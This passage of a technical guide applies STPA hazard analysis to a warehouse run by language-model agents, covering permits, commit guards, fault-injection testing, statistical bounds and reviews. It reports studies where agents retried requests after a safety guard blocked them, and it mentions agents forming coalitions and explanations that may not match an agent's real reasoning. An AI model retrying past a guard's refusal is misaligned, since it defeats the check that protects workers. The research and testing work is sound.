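4. The first program resumes and sends its write with the number 33. The server rejects it because it has already accepted 34.

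The first program doesn't need to detect that its lease has expired, but the server has to check the numbers, which many existing devices and services can't do. antirez, who designed the locking algorithm that Kleppmann was criticising, also disputed the remedy. One of his objections was that most systems that need guaranteed exclusive use already have a problem once two programs hold the lock. This is a serious limitation for physical systems, because rejecting a late command doesn't remove a robot that is already in the aisle.

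Numbers don't stop an agent from repeating an action either. If the dispatch agent sends a robot for an order and gets no reply, it may plan again, obtain a new permit and send a second robot. It has then carried out the order twice, even though it used each permit only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-use permits can't prevent this unless the issuer keeps a lasting record of the authorised action, the user's confirmation and how many times the agent may still carry out the action. An ordinary server with the same record worked as well as the paper's own system, so the record mattered more than the design of the permit. In the warehouse, the issuer should therefore record permits by order number.

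### Checking versions and conditions

Holding a lock while an agent deliberates can keep other agents waiting for minutes. A commit guard avoids this by checking and writing in one indivisible step when the action takes effect. Designers have to decide what the guard checks. With a version check, each record has a number that rises with every change, and the write succeeds only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. With a condition check, the write succeeds only if specified conditions still hold, such as "the data passed validation and are not already in use".

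Zheng and colleagues compared the two in ShiftGuard, a test system with 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting somebody access. They listed the conditions under which each operation is safe, and paired changes that violate those conditions with similar harmless ones. They ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database. If a method left a gap between its check and its write, they made each change happen in that gap. They tested each method on 3,520 decisions.

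| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Block if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Block if a stated condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
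| Lock the record, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

These percentages depend on the mix of cases. The first two methods went wrong in 45.5 per cent of decisions because 1,600 of the 3,520 involved a harmful change, and both methods failed in every one. Similarly, 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record that the agent had read, and the version check blocked all of those. Locking the record produced the most safe completions because the conflicting change had to wait. The lock covered only the final check and write, so others didn't have to wait while an agent deliberated.

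Indivisible checks cost very little. The typical delay was between 0.1 and 0.7 milliseconds.

A separate check did much better when changes arrived by chance. In one test, 16 programs made mostly harmful changes while agents waited 0.3 s between reading and acting. Without a check, 66 per cent of attempted writes were unsafe. With a separate check just before the write, at most 0.2 per cent were unsafe across all tests of this kind. Such a check may therefore be good enough for an action that people can easily reverse. It would offer much less protection if the agent kept deliberating after the check, or if an attacker could time the change.

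#### Where the version number comes from

A version check can fail if the agent supplies the version number. Suppose the agent reads version 17 of a record, and a failed validation then changes the record to version 18. If the agent mistakenly writes 18 in its request, the numbers match and the unsafe write succeeds. This happened in 4.9 per cent of 3,456 decisions based on requests from three models. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its requests, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. When the software that supplied the reading kept the version number itself, no unsafe write succeeded.

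#### What the conditions leave out

Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that their stated conditions did not cover. The condition check let all five through in every trial.

| What changed before the action | Condition check | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting access expired | Missed | Caught |
| A newer copy of the data went into use | Missed | Caught |
| Someone else began replacing the same password or key | Missed | Caught |
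| Another job began to use the file due for deletion | Missed | Missed |
| The shared allowance of computing capacity ran out | Missed | Missed |

The version check caught the first three changes because they altered the record itself, but it missed the other two because they altered information stored elsewhere. A version check can therefore catch some dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks many safe actions. For a serious hazard, designers could check both the version and the stated conditions, and have a person review any action whose record has changed although every condition still holds.

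The contexts in the table of unsafe control actions are a good starting point for the conditions. Leaving one out can make a safeguard fail. When the researchers removed the condition about permission, every change that withdrew permission got through. Reading the permission from an old copy had the same effect.

The researchers then tried to repair the check for deleting a file by adding the condition that no job refers to the file. This worked if the reference was already in the database when the deletion began. When adding the reference overlapped with the deletion, the deletion went wrong in all 100 trials, because the check could use a view of the data from before the reference appeared. The repair worked in every trial once both operations had to lock the same record first. A guard on one command may therefore not be enough if another controller can break the condition without going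 through the same control.

#### What agents do after a refusal

An agent may repeat a blocked request. Zheng and colleagues tested this with four models, in cases where no retry would have been safe:

| What the agent learns after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated reading | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
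| A condition has failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition has failed, with its current value | 1.6% |

A good explanation reduces the number of attempts, but the guard still has to stop the rest. These models had only about 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and stronger ones might copy version numbers or respond to refusals more reliably. The main results for the guards came from scripted requests, so they depend less on the models. But those tests used one database with artificial changes, and the same team wrote both the conditions and the program that judged the outcomes.

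### Undoing an action

Some systems let actions go ahead, then use compensating actions to reverse any that turn out to conflict. CoAgent, by Lyu and colleagues, combines compensating actions with notices that let agents repair their own work.

The system ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides what to redo. If notices went in both directions, they could continue indefinitely. For example, if one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* while another has to set *y* to half of *x*, each change would prompt another.

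If changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, the system may have to undo the lower-ranked agent's change before applying the higher-ranked agent's. Each tool therefore prepares a way to undo its action before taking it, for example by copying a database before deleting it. Emails and payments cannot be undone, so the system holds them until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials each:

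| Method | Speed compared with working one at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Start again after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, and 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Agents misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials |

In the earlier example of the faulty geo service, CoAgent told the release agent that geo's version had changed. The release agent corrected its trial copy with one command and kept the rest of its work.

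CoAgent suits software in which a brief error does no lasting harm. Its formal guarantee assumes that agents judge every notice correctly, but they did not always do so. CoAgent would be unsuitable for the aisle, because closing the gate reverses the command to open it but doesn't bring back a worker who has already walked through. Before relying on a compensating action, the analyst should ask what could happen before it takes effect and whether it would restore everything that matters.

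### Redesigning the aisle

A separate path for workers would be safest, but if the warehouse has no room for one, the designers can give a single controller authority over who uses the aisle. This permit controller is a small device with conventional software and no language model. It has one permit, which either a robot or a worker can hold. The dispatch and access agents can request the permit but can't override a refusal. The gate unlocks from the outside only while a worker holds the permit, and a robot's drive runs in the aisle only while that robot holds it.

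The original sequence would now end differently:

| Time | What happens | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The dispatch agent requests entry, and a robot drives in | Robot holds permit 41 |
| 5 s | The access agent asks to open the gate, and the controller refuses | Robot holds permit 41 |
| 14 s | The robot leaves, and its drive confirms that it can no longer run in the aisle | Free |
| 15 s | The access agent asks again, and the gate unlocks | Worker holds permit 42 |

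If both requests arrive at the same time, the controller handles one first and refuses the other. The agents may still act on stale readings, but the controller now refuses outdated requests.

The permit numbers need an extra safeguard in the aisle. In Kleppmann's example, one server receives both numbers, but here the gate lock could receive permit 42 while a robot's drive has received only permit 41. The drive might then accept a delayed command under permit 41 and move towards the worker. The controller therefore has to cancel permit 41 and receive the drive's confirmation before it issues permit 42.

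Workers leave through a one-way turnstile beside the gate. It opens from the inside without a permit, and pushing it cuts power to the robots' drives. This resolves the conflict between R-1 and R-2, because a worker can leave without letting anyone enter.

People may still climb over the gate or walk in through the robots' entrance. Each robot therefore has a sensor that detects a person ahead and triggers the brakes directly, without involving the monitoring agent. Suppose braking begins 0.2 s after detection, with the same speeds as in the age budget. The robot then needs a starting distance of:

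3.6 × 0.2 + 2 + 3.2 = 5.9 m

With the monitoring agent's 7 s delay, the robot needed to be 30.4 m from a person to stop in time. With the sensor, it needs 5.9 m, so the sensor must detect people reliably at that distance, plus a margin. If someone runs towards the robot at 3 m/s, the required distance rises to 9 m. The sensor can't replace the permit, because a worker who climbs over the gate 4 m in front of a robot would be too close for it to stop in time.

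Sharing one permit also delays some robots. If workers visit twice an hour for three minutes each time, they occupy the aisle for a tenth of the time, so about one robot request in ten would have to wait, for a minute and a half on average. At 15 visits an hour, workers would occupy the aisle for 45 minutes of each hour, and the separate path might be worth its cost.

### Analysing the redesign

The permit controller can issue unsafe commands too, so the analyst repeats the steps of STPA for the new design. Suppose the designers make the worker's permit a lease that expires after five minutes, but the worker needs seven to restock a shelf. Even with every device working as designed, the controller gives the permit to a robot after five minutes, and the robot drives in while the worker is still there [H-1.1].

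Cancelling a permit does not remove a person from the aisle, whereas a storage server can reject a late write from a program whose lease has expired. An expired permit should therefore raise an alarm and leave the robots' drives disabled. The controller should release the permit only when it has confirmation that the aisle is empty. The robots must also stay out when a permit holder stops responding, because that person may be injured. *LeaseGuard* treats a lease as stale when the task it protects is no longer healthy, which is reasonable for a crashed program but unsafe for a worker in the aisle.

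Counting people at the gate and the turnstile is not enough to confirm that the aisle is empty. If two workers enter together and the gate counts them as one, the count returns to zero when the first leaves, even though the second is still inside. The designers could install sensors that cover the whole aisle. The sensors must send different signals for "nobody detected" and "sensor fault", because a broken sensor also detects nobody.

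| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The permit controller gives a robot the permit while a person is inside [H-1.1] | A worker's permit expires, or one of two workers leaves | R-5: The controller must not release a worker's permit until the sensors confirm that the aisle is empty |
| The permit controller gives a worker the permit while a robot can still move [H-1.2] | The robot's drive has not received the cancellation | R-6: The controller must wait for the drive's confirmation |
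| The permit controller keeps the permit although the aisle is empty [H-3] | A sensor has failed | R-7: The controller must report the fault to the supervisor within 30 s |
| The supervisor resets the permit while a person is inside [H-1.1] | The supervisor relies on a screen in the office | R-8: The reset switch must be at the aisle, and the supervisor must inspect the aisle before using it |

The site safety engineer could own R-5 to R-7, and the supervisor's manager could own R-8, which depends on staffing and training as well as the switch.

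A failed sensor now stops work instead of exposing anyone to a moving robot. R-4 requires the aisle to be back in use within 60 s. An inspection would often take longer, so the owners have to agree on a longer limit for sensor faults. They also have to keep these faults rare, because if the supervisor walks to the aisle several times a shift and finds it empty each time, somebody may start resetting the permit without looking.

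## Testing the scenarios and monitoring the system in use

A loss scenario predicts how a system could behave, so testers can check it. In the aisle, they would try to make the original agents open the gate onto a moving robot, then repeat the attempt with the permit controller in place. The first test is still useful even though the warehouse is replacing the original design. If the original agents never open the gate onto a moving robot, either the scenario is wrong or the test can't produce it, and the redesign passing the same test would be little evidence that it prevents the accident.

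### Choosing a test

Testers can derive tests from the results of STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach*, turn the variables in a controller's model and its safety constraints into a diagram of states and transitions. Their tool checks the diagram against the constraints, generates test cases from it and links each case to a requirement, so testers can see which requirements have no test. They demonstrated this on a Lego robot's cruise control, which has far fewer possible behaviours than a language-model agent.

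Each method of testing leaves something out:

| Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the real agents act in a virtual aisle | The agents avoided the hazard under the simulated conditions | Whatever the simulation simplifies, such as how people walk |
| Replay: the agents face situations from old logs | The agents decide acceptably in situations that have already occurred | New situations, and the consequences of a different decision |
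| Fault injection: testers delay, drop, repeat or reorder messages | The system tolerates those faults at those points | Other faults, other points and most combinations |
| Formal model: a program tries every order of events in a small model | No order within the model's limits violates the constraint | Everything outside the model, and whether the real system matches it |
| Staged deployment: real use on a growing scale | The system worked with real people at that scale | Rare events, and use after any extra supervision ends |

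Replay lets testers compare two versions of an agent with little effort. If the logs contain 500 decisions by the access agent on whether to open the gate, testers can give a new model the same readings and compare its decisions. But if the new model refuses to open the gate where the old one opened it, the logs don't record what the worker would have done next. To find out, testers can restore the saved state and let the system run from there, as Huang and colleagues did with coding agents in *SWE-Shift*.

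*agent-risk* (2026) uses logged and restored runs to assess the risk of changing an agent. It warns that comparing such an estimate with live runs checks only the overall rate, because errors at different points can cancel out. For example, an estimate that is too low for busy mornings and too high for quiet nights could still match the overall rate.

### Disturbing the messages

Lost and late messages are rare in ordinary tests, so testers have to create them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, placed an interceptor between agents that changed a message before the receiver read it. In the comparison runs, the same interceptor passed messages through unchanged. The study covered more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work.

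The researchers also checked that each fault had reached its target. In their main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never took effect because the run ended first. Counting those runs as passes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. This share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing, 26.3 per cent when its content was wrong, and zero when a message missed its deadline. A system can therefore handle lost messages well and still accept incomplete ones. In the warehouse, testers should check what happens when a board reading lacks the entry for robots, as well as when there is no reading.

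Test results also depend on where testers introduce the fault. When Zhou and colleagues duplicated network packets, the agents did not receive duplicate messages, but they did receive duplicates when a program retried a request. A tester who tried only duplicate packets could wrongly conclude that the dispatch agent would never send two robots for one order.

A correct final result can hide earlier errors. In one set of runs, the agents completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2 per cent of the runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. A second route had delivered the right evidence to the agent that made the final decision. Across the main experiment, the arrangement with this second route completed 53.0 per cent of tasks under faults, compared with about 3 per cent for two arrangements without it. That gap depends on the choice of faults, because five of the six types occurred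 after the routes divided. For faults before the split, the difference was less than one percentage point. Likewise, two screens showing the same status board would not protect the supervisor from an error on the board.

Small delays can also grow. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test that delayed one message between agents by one second. In a simple two-agent program, the delay added 1.3 s to the run on average. In ChatDev, a multi-agent programming system with several phases, it added 59 s on average, but the median was 6.6 s. Some of this could be ordinary variation, because a run that happened to take a minute longer would count as a sixtyfold increase in the original delay.

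Repeating a test helps to separate a fault's effect from such variation. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds timeouts, usage limits and partial responses to agents' tool calls, but its main experiment ran each configuration only twice. If a failure occurs in one run in ten, there is an 81 per cent chance that it will not occur in either run.

### Checking every order of events

A formal model can cover every order of events, which live trials can't guarantee. Suppose each agent in the original aisle reads the board once and then acts once. These four events can happen in six orders. In two of them, one agent acts before the other reads, so the second agent sees the change and waits. In the other four, both agents read before either acts, and the worker meets the robot. A model checker does the same search when there are too many orders to list by hand.

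A small model like Khan's is enough to prove that a dangerous order exists, but a finding that there are none depends on the model's assumptions. Khan's model treats an agent's output as fully determined by what it read, whereas real language models can respond differently to the same input. The analysis of the six orders above assumes that the board updates instantly. If it lags, even the two safe orders can become dangerous. The model also contains no distances, so it can't show whether a robot's sensor detects people early enough.

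To narrow the gap between model and system, Khan also proved that the code of three programs for managing shared data follows the model. Few owners of multi-agent systems will prove this for every component, but doing so is practical for the permit controller because it is small.

### Why simulated results may not carry over

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues offer a toolkit of simulation, logged data, comparison with baselines, adversarial testing and benchmarks of individual abilities. They consider simulation the main tool before deployment because an agent's decision depends on everything that has happened in the run so far. Testing with single prompts therefore can't show how a team of agents behaves after an hour of messages.

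Their central argument concerns validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the decision that people base on it. They distinguish five kinds, which raise these questions in the warehouse:

| Kind of validity | Question about the aisle tests |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests include groups of workers, slow agents and busy periods? |
| Criterion | Do designs that do well in the tests have fewer near misses in use? |
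| Construct | Does the number of refused gate requests measure danger, or only how busy the aisle is? |
| External | Would the agents and workers behave the same way in the real warehouse? |
| Consequential | Who could get hurt if managers rely on a test that missed a hazard? |

The usual weakness of simulations is external validity, meaning that their results may not hold in real use. An agent may choose well among three tools in a simulation but badly among the thirty it has in use. Short runs end before agents have adapted to each other, and clean inputs don't reveal the problems that messy ones would cause. A simulated worker might always walk at 1.6 m/s, while real workers run, stop to talk, or learn that the gate is slow and press the button early. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because a detailed simulation is harder to match to a particular site.

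Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 3, the warehouse would plan for 6 per cent. The factor should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation, but its exact size is a matter of judgement. The method does not work when a simulation produces no failures, because the result is zero whatever the factor.

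They therefore recommend four stages: simulation, tests in a realistic but isolated environment, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous one, the team should find out why before going further. Pilot results can be misleading because pilots are often supervised more closely than normal use. For example, a supervisor who stands beside the aisle for a month may prevent the encounters that the pilot was supposed to reveal.

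### Isolating the effect of interaction

To find out whether a failure depends on interaction, testers can run the same tasks with one agent, with several agents that can't communicate, and with the full system. These invented figures show failures in 1,000 runs:

| Failure | One agent | Several without communication | Full system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads a blurred image | 20 | 20 | 20 | A single agent has the same weakness |
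| A worker meets a moving robot | 2 | 60 | 25 | Dividing the work creates the danger, and the status board removes part of it |
| A wrong stock figure leads to a wrong order | 10 | 10 | 40 | Agents pass on the error |

Without the middle column, a tester might blame the status board for the 25 encounters in the aisle. To stop communication, the tester has to remove shared files and boards as well as messages.

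The model and the computing budget must stay the same throughout, or a team might do better only because it processed more text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains why a team has no automatic advantage. Messages that summarise a body of information can't contain more information about the right answer than the original did, so an ideal agent with the whole original would do at least as well as a team that relies on the messages. Real models can overlook things in a long text, so a team may still do better in practice.

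Arrangements of agents with the same limits can still use different amounts of resources, so testers should record what each one used. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same maximum number of iterations, but still measured coordination overheads of 58 to 515 per cent relative to a single agent. A fixed budget also leaves each agent in a team with less than a single agent would have. If a failure disappears when every agent gets more, the team's budget may have been too small.

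### An audit of 44 evaluations

Published evaluations often omit these comparisons. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and audited the 44 whose main contribution was an evaluation.

For 21 of the 44, a single-agent run could have shown whether interaction made the failure worse, but only six included one. The other 15 showed that a failure occurred in a multi-agent system, but not that the system's structure contributed to it.

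Some failures, such as agents forming a coalition, have no single-agent version. The tester then has to keep the agents and change the relation between them, for instance by removing one communication link. Of the 36 evaluations that examined such failures, 12 made a comparison of this kind. (Some evaluations belong to both groups.)

The audit found other faults that could equally affect tests of accidental failures:

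- **Unclear measures:** Thirteen evaluations calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. If six of ten runs each contain one harmful message among ten, the rate is 60 per cent of runs but only 6 per cent of messages.
- **Records without causes:** Twenty evaluations used complete records of what the agents did, but only one of these explicitly reported which events depended on which. A record may show that one agent received a false message and that another later acted, without showing that the message led to the action.
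- **Missing details:** Only 18 evaluations gave the exact number of agents.
- **Fixed membership:** In 42 evaluations, no agent could join or leave. The other two let the system create agents, but under a single administrator.

Yang and colleagues recommend recording the dependencies between events, then testing the suspected path by replaying the run or removing a step. Their figures come from their own classification of security research, so they may not hold for tests of accidental harm. Even so, the lack of evaluations in which agents join or leave the system is a serious problem for anyone who deploys agents in open environments.

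### A test plan for the aisle

The testers use a dummy in place of a worker and run both designs under the same conditions. They vary the order of the two commands: the robot goes first, the gate opens first, or both happen at once. They also vary the age of the board reading behind each command from 0 to 7 s in steps of 1 s, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 conditions. When one command comes first, the other follows 1 s later, as in the original sequence. A script replaces the agents' deliberation, because real agents wouldn't act at exactly the chosen moment.

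The analysis predicts the following results for the original design:

| Age of the reading | Commands 1 s apart | Commands at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No encounter | Depends on which command the system handles first |
| 1 s | Depends on whether the board updates before the reading | Encounter |
| 2–7 s | Encounter | Encounter |

If the results differ, the analyst has misunderstood the timing. In the redesigned aisle, the permit controller should prevent an encounter in all 24 conditions. The range ends at 7 s because that is the longest delay in the original system, but the slow program in the AWS outage showed that delays can far exceed their usual length, so the testers should add a command that arrives ten minutes late.

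The new design also depends on messages that the original didn't have:

| Disturbance | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delay: the robot's drive confirms the end of its permit 7 s late | The gate stays locked until then |
| Loss: the confirmation never arrives | The gate stays locked, but a person inside can still leave |
| Duplication: the dispatch agent requests a robot twice for one order | One robot enters |
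| Reordering: a command under an old permit arrives after a worker has received a new one | The robot does not move |

After the scripted tests, the testers should let the real agents run the aisle, since an agent may do something that no script includes.

### What 300 clean trials would establish

Suppose the redesigned aisle completes 300 trials without a collision. If the true chance of a collision in each trial is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

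1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 3/300 = 1%

With fewer trials, the bound is much looser. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

For the warehouse, 1 per cent is a weak guarantee. If each trial represents one gate request and workers make two requests an hour, a 1 per cent collision rate would mean a collision every 50 hours on average. A design that causes one collision in 1,000 requests would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials.

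Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use, and scripted trials are neither. The permit controller runs conventional software, so 300 repetitions of one script would probably all give the same result, which is closer to one trial than to 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly argues that repeated attempts at one task, in the results AI developers publish, can't replace independent trials.

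The testers also chose the delays, so the share of trials that end badly reflects their choices. In the ShiftGuard tests, for example, a separate check let through every harmful change that the researchers timed to fall into its gap, but almost none that arrived by chance. Khan reports a safeguard that worked in all 120 sessions where it was needed, with an upper bound of 2.5 per cent on its failure rate. That bound applies only to sessions like those in the experiment.

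The 1 per cent bound would hold only if the testers drew request times, walking speeds and group sizes at random from records of real use, reset the system between trials and fixed the number of trials in advance. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents still depend on assumptions about the model and about how results carry over, and that audits do not test these assumptions. If the trials take place in a simulation, the testers can at least apply the safety factor to the 1 per cent bound instead of to zero.

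The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions as a whole. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, plans a few hundred trials for each condition in which it would claim a rate below 1 per cent. At 300 trials each, the 24 conditions in the aisle would take 7,200 trials.

Scripted trials are still the better way to look for flaws, because a script can make every trial include a gate request close enough to a robot request to cause an overlap. In the original aisle, about one gate request in 40 was that close, so 300 random requests would include only seven or eight such cases.

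### Measures for a system in use

Once the aisle is in use, the warehouse can check whether the assumptions of the analysis still hold. The limits below are examples, and the owners of the requirements would have to set the actual ones.

| Measure | Assumption behind it | Result to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of an observation when a controller acts on it | A robot starts to brake within 0.2 s of detecting a person | Any longer delay |
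| Overlapping writes, where one controller changes an item between another's reading and action | Only the permit controller decides who may use the aisle | Any permit change from another source |
| Blocked actions | About one robot request in ten has to wait | The share doubles, or falls to zero on a busy day |
| Time from alert to intervention | The supervisor suspends the dispatch agent as soon as the monitoring agent's heartbeat stops | A response that takes more than a minute |
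| Number and age of exceptions | The rules in force are the ones that the analyst studied | An exception older than 30 days |
| Robots braking for a person | People enter only with a permit | Every case |

Low or steady counts can be misleading. If the permit controller stops refusing requests, the agents may have become better at waiting, or somebody may have bypassed the controller. If there are three exceptions every month, they could be three new ones a month, each lasting a day, or the same three remaining open all year.

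The log should record the times of both the reading and the action, so that analysts can measure the age of the observation. It should also identify the reading behind each command. Yang and colleagues found that most records omit this kind of dependency.

Messages between agents are harder to monitor because they are text. A second language model can search them for ignored requests or unclear terms, but it also makes mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing its judgements with people's on a sample of messages, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the models or the connections between agents change. They also caution that an agent's explanation of a decision may not reflect how the agent reached it. The recorded readings, commands and times are better evidence.

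### When to reopen the analysis

Reid and colleagues argue that an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent, because small changes can alter how a whole team of agents behaves. Redoing the whole analysis after every edit would be impractical, but the links between requirements, unsafe control actions and hazards show which parts a change affects.

| Change | What to reopen | Example in the aisle |
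|---|---|---|
| New model | Loss scenarios, time limits and tests | The new access agent repeats refused requests every second and delays other messages |
| New tool | Unsafe control actions, because the agent has a new command | The access agent can now reset a permit |
| New agent | The control structure and the combinations of commands | A second dispatch agent raises the number of command pairs among the agents from five to nine |
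| New permission | The control structure, and the contexts in which the command is unsafe | The monitoring agent may now restart a stopped robot, which can cause H-1.3 |
| Reworded prompt | Tests, and then the scenarios if the results change | The dispatch agent's instructions now stress speed |
| A measure beyond its limit | The assumption behind that measure | Robots brake for people who have no permit |

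A change in how people use the aisle, such as groups entering instead of single workers, also calls for new tests.

If a supplier runs the dispatch agent, the contract should require notice of changes and enough time to repeat the tests. The warehouse can also run a small, fixed set of test requests every day. A sudden difference in the answers or response times would suggest an unannounced change, although ordinary variation between runs will cause some false alarms.

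## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

A manager, insurer or regulator may have to accept or reject a hazard analysis without having taken part in it. Five checks are more informative than the analysis's length, because an analysis that lists hundreds of unsafe control actions can still omit the controller that causes the accident. The reviewer should make the checks in order, because a mistake early in the analysis may force the analyst to redo everything after it.

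### Five checks for a reviewer

| Check | What to ask the analyst for | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A list of what the analysis leaves out, with reasons | The boundary follows a contract or a department, and every loss is the owner's |
| Missing controllers | Who gives each command, and who can change the rules behind it | Sentences that name nobody, such as "access is reviewed regularly" |
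| Model variables | A source and a maximum age for everything a controller needs to know | "Real-time data", or the same age limit for every variable |
| Pairs of controllers | The combinations of commands that the analyst examined | No unsafe control action mentions what another controller is doing |
| Traceability | The path from a loss that the reviewer picks to a test result | The path ends in an instruction to an agent, with no test |

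The reviewer could check the boundary of the warehouse analysis by asking who enters the aisle besides the workers who collect orders. For example, a technician repairing a stuck robot might switch its drive to manual, which could bypass the permit controller.

The reviewer should check for missing controllers by comparing the diagram with the permissions set in the real system. Every account that can open the gate, move a robot or change the permit controller's software should belong to a controller on the diagram. A supplier's remote maintenance account is easy to forget because nobody uses it on a normal day.

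The check on model variables shows a gap in the redesigned aisle. R-5 makes the permit controller wait until the sensors confirm that the aisle is empty, but it sets no maximum age for that confirmation. Suppose the sensors report an empty aisle just after a worker leaves through the turnstile. The worker's permit is still valid, so the gate is unlocked and a colleague walks in. If the controller acts on the earlier report, it gives the permit to a robot while the colleague is inside [H-1.1]. The controller should lock the gate, take a new reading, and only then release the permit.

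To check how well an analysis covers pairs of controllers, the reviewer can start by counting the pairs of commands it lists. An analyst who lists only 40 of the 1,125 pairs in the earlier ten-agent example should explain how they chose them.

Tracing the losses forward reveals another gap in the aisle analysis. The analyst added H-4, the gate closing on a person, after finding UCA-9, but neither requirements R-1 to R-8 nor the test plan addresses it. The site safety engineer could add a requirement that the gate reopen as soon as it touches anyone, and test it with a dummy in the gateway.

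A large analysis may contain too many paths for a reviewer to follow them all, so the reviewer can check a random sample. If one path in ten has a gap, a sample of 10 has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such path, and a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance. The reviewer should choose the sample, because an analyst might pick the paths they know best.

A reviewer has good reason to reject an analysis if its diagram omits a controller or its boundary excludes people at risk, because the tables based on the diagram are then unreliable. If one variable lacks an age limit or one hazard lacks a test, the reviewer can usually accept the analysis on condition that a named person adds what is missing before the system goes into use.

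### Comparisons with older methods

An analysis can pass all five checks even if another method would have found more hazards. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA. Three groups of seven students used every method once, each time on a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft system TCAS. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours to produce a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

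| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

The differences in effectiveness and the extra time that STPA took were both statistically significant. STPA groups took 23 per cent longer than FMEA groups but listed 36 per cent more requirements, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use.

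The experiment provides weaker evidence than one would expect from 21 participants, because they produced only nine joint lists. The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers apparently counted a requirement again whenever another method produced it. This measure favours long lists and does not show what share of the real hazards each method found. The types in the second row came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Experienced analysts might get different results from students with a few hours of training.

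In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found less difference between the methods. One of the researchers had already used STPA to analyse a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Another then applied FMEA to the same system, using the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time.

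STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, leaving 11 found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. (A diagram in the paper gives nine for STPA alone, apparently because it subtracts 13 from 22.) Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods give similar results, although STPA identified causes in more detail, especially missing and delayed messages. Two of the 19 unmatched hazards involved interactions between components, and both were found by STPA.

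These results contradict Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found. One of the hazards STPA missed was an attacker impersonating a measuring device. Neither analysis identified any human errors, although the driver has to respond to the warning and can take over the braking. But each method had only one analyst, so the differences in results may be due more to the analysts than to the methods.

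Sulaman and colleagues also point out that people involved in developing STPA did earlier comparisons. In one, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents.

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to AI systems and illustrated the adapted method with three case studies. They report that it can detect potential sources of harm in both the development and operation of these systems. Case studies can show that STPA is usable for machine learning, but to show that it finds more sources of harm than another method, researchers would have to apply both to the same system.

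### From more scenarios to fewer accidents

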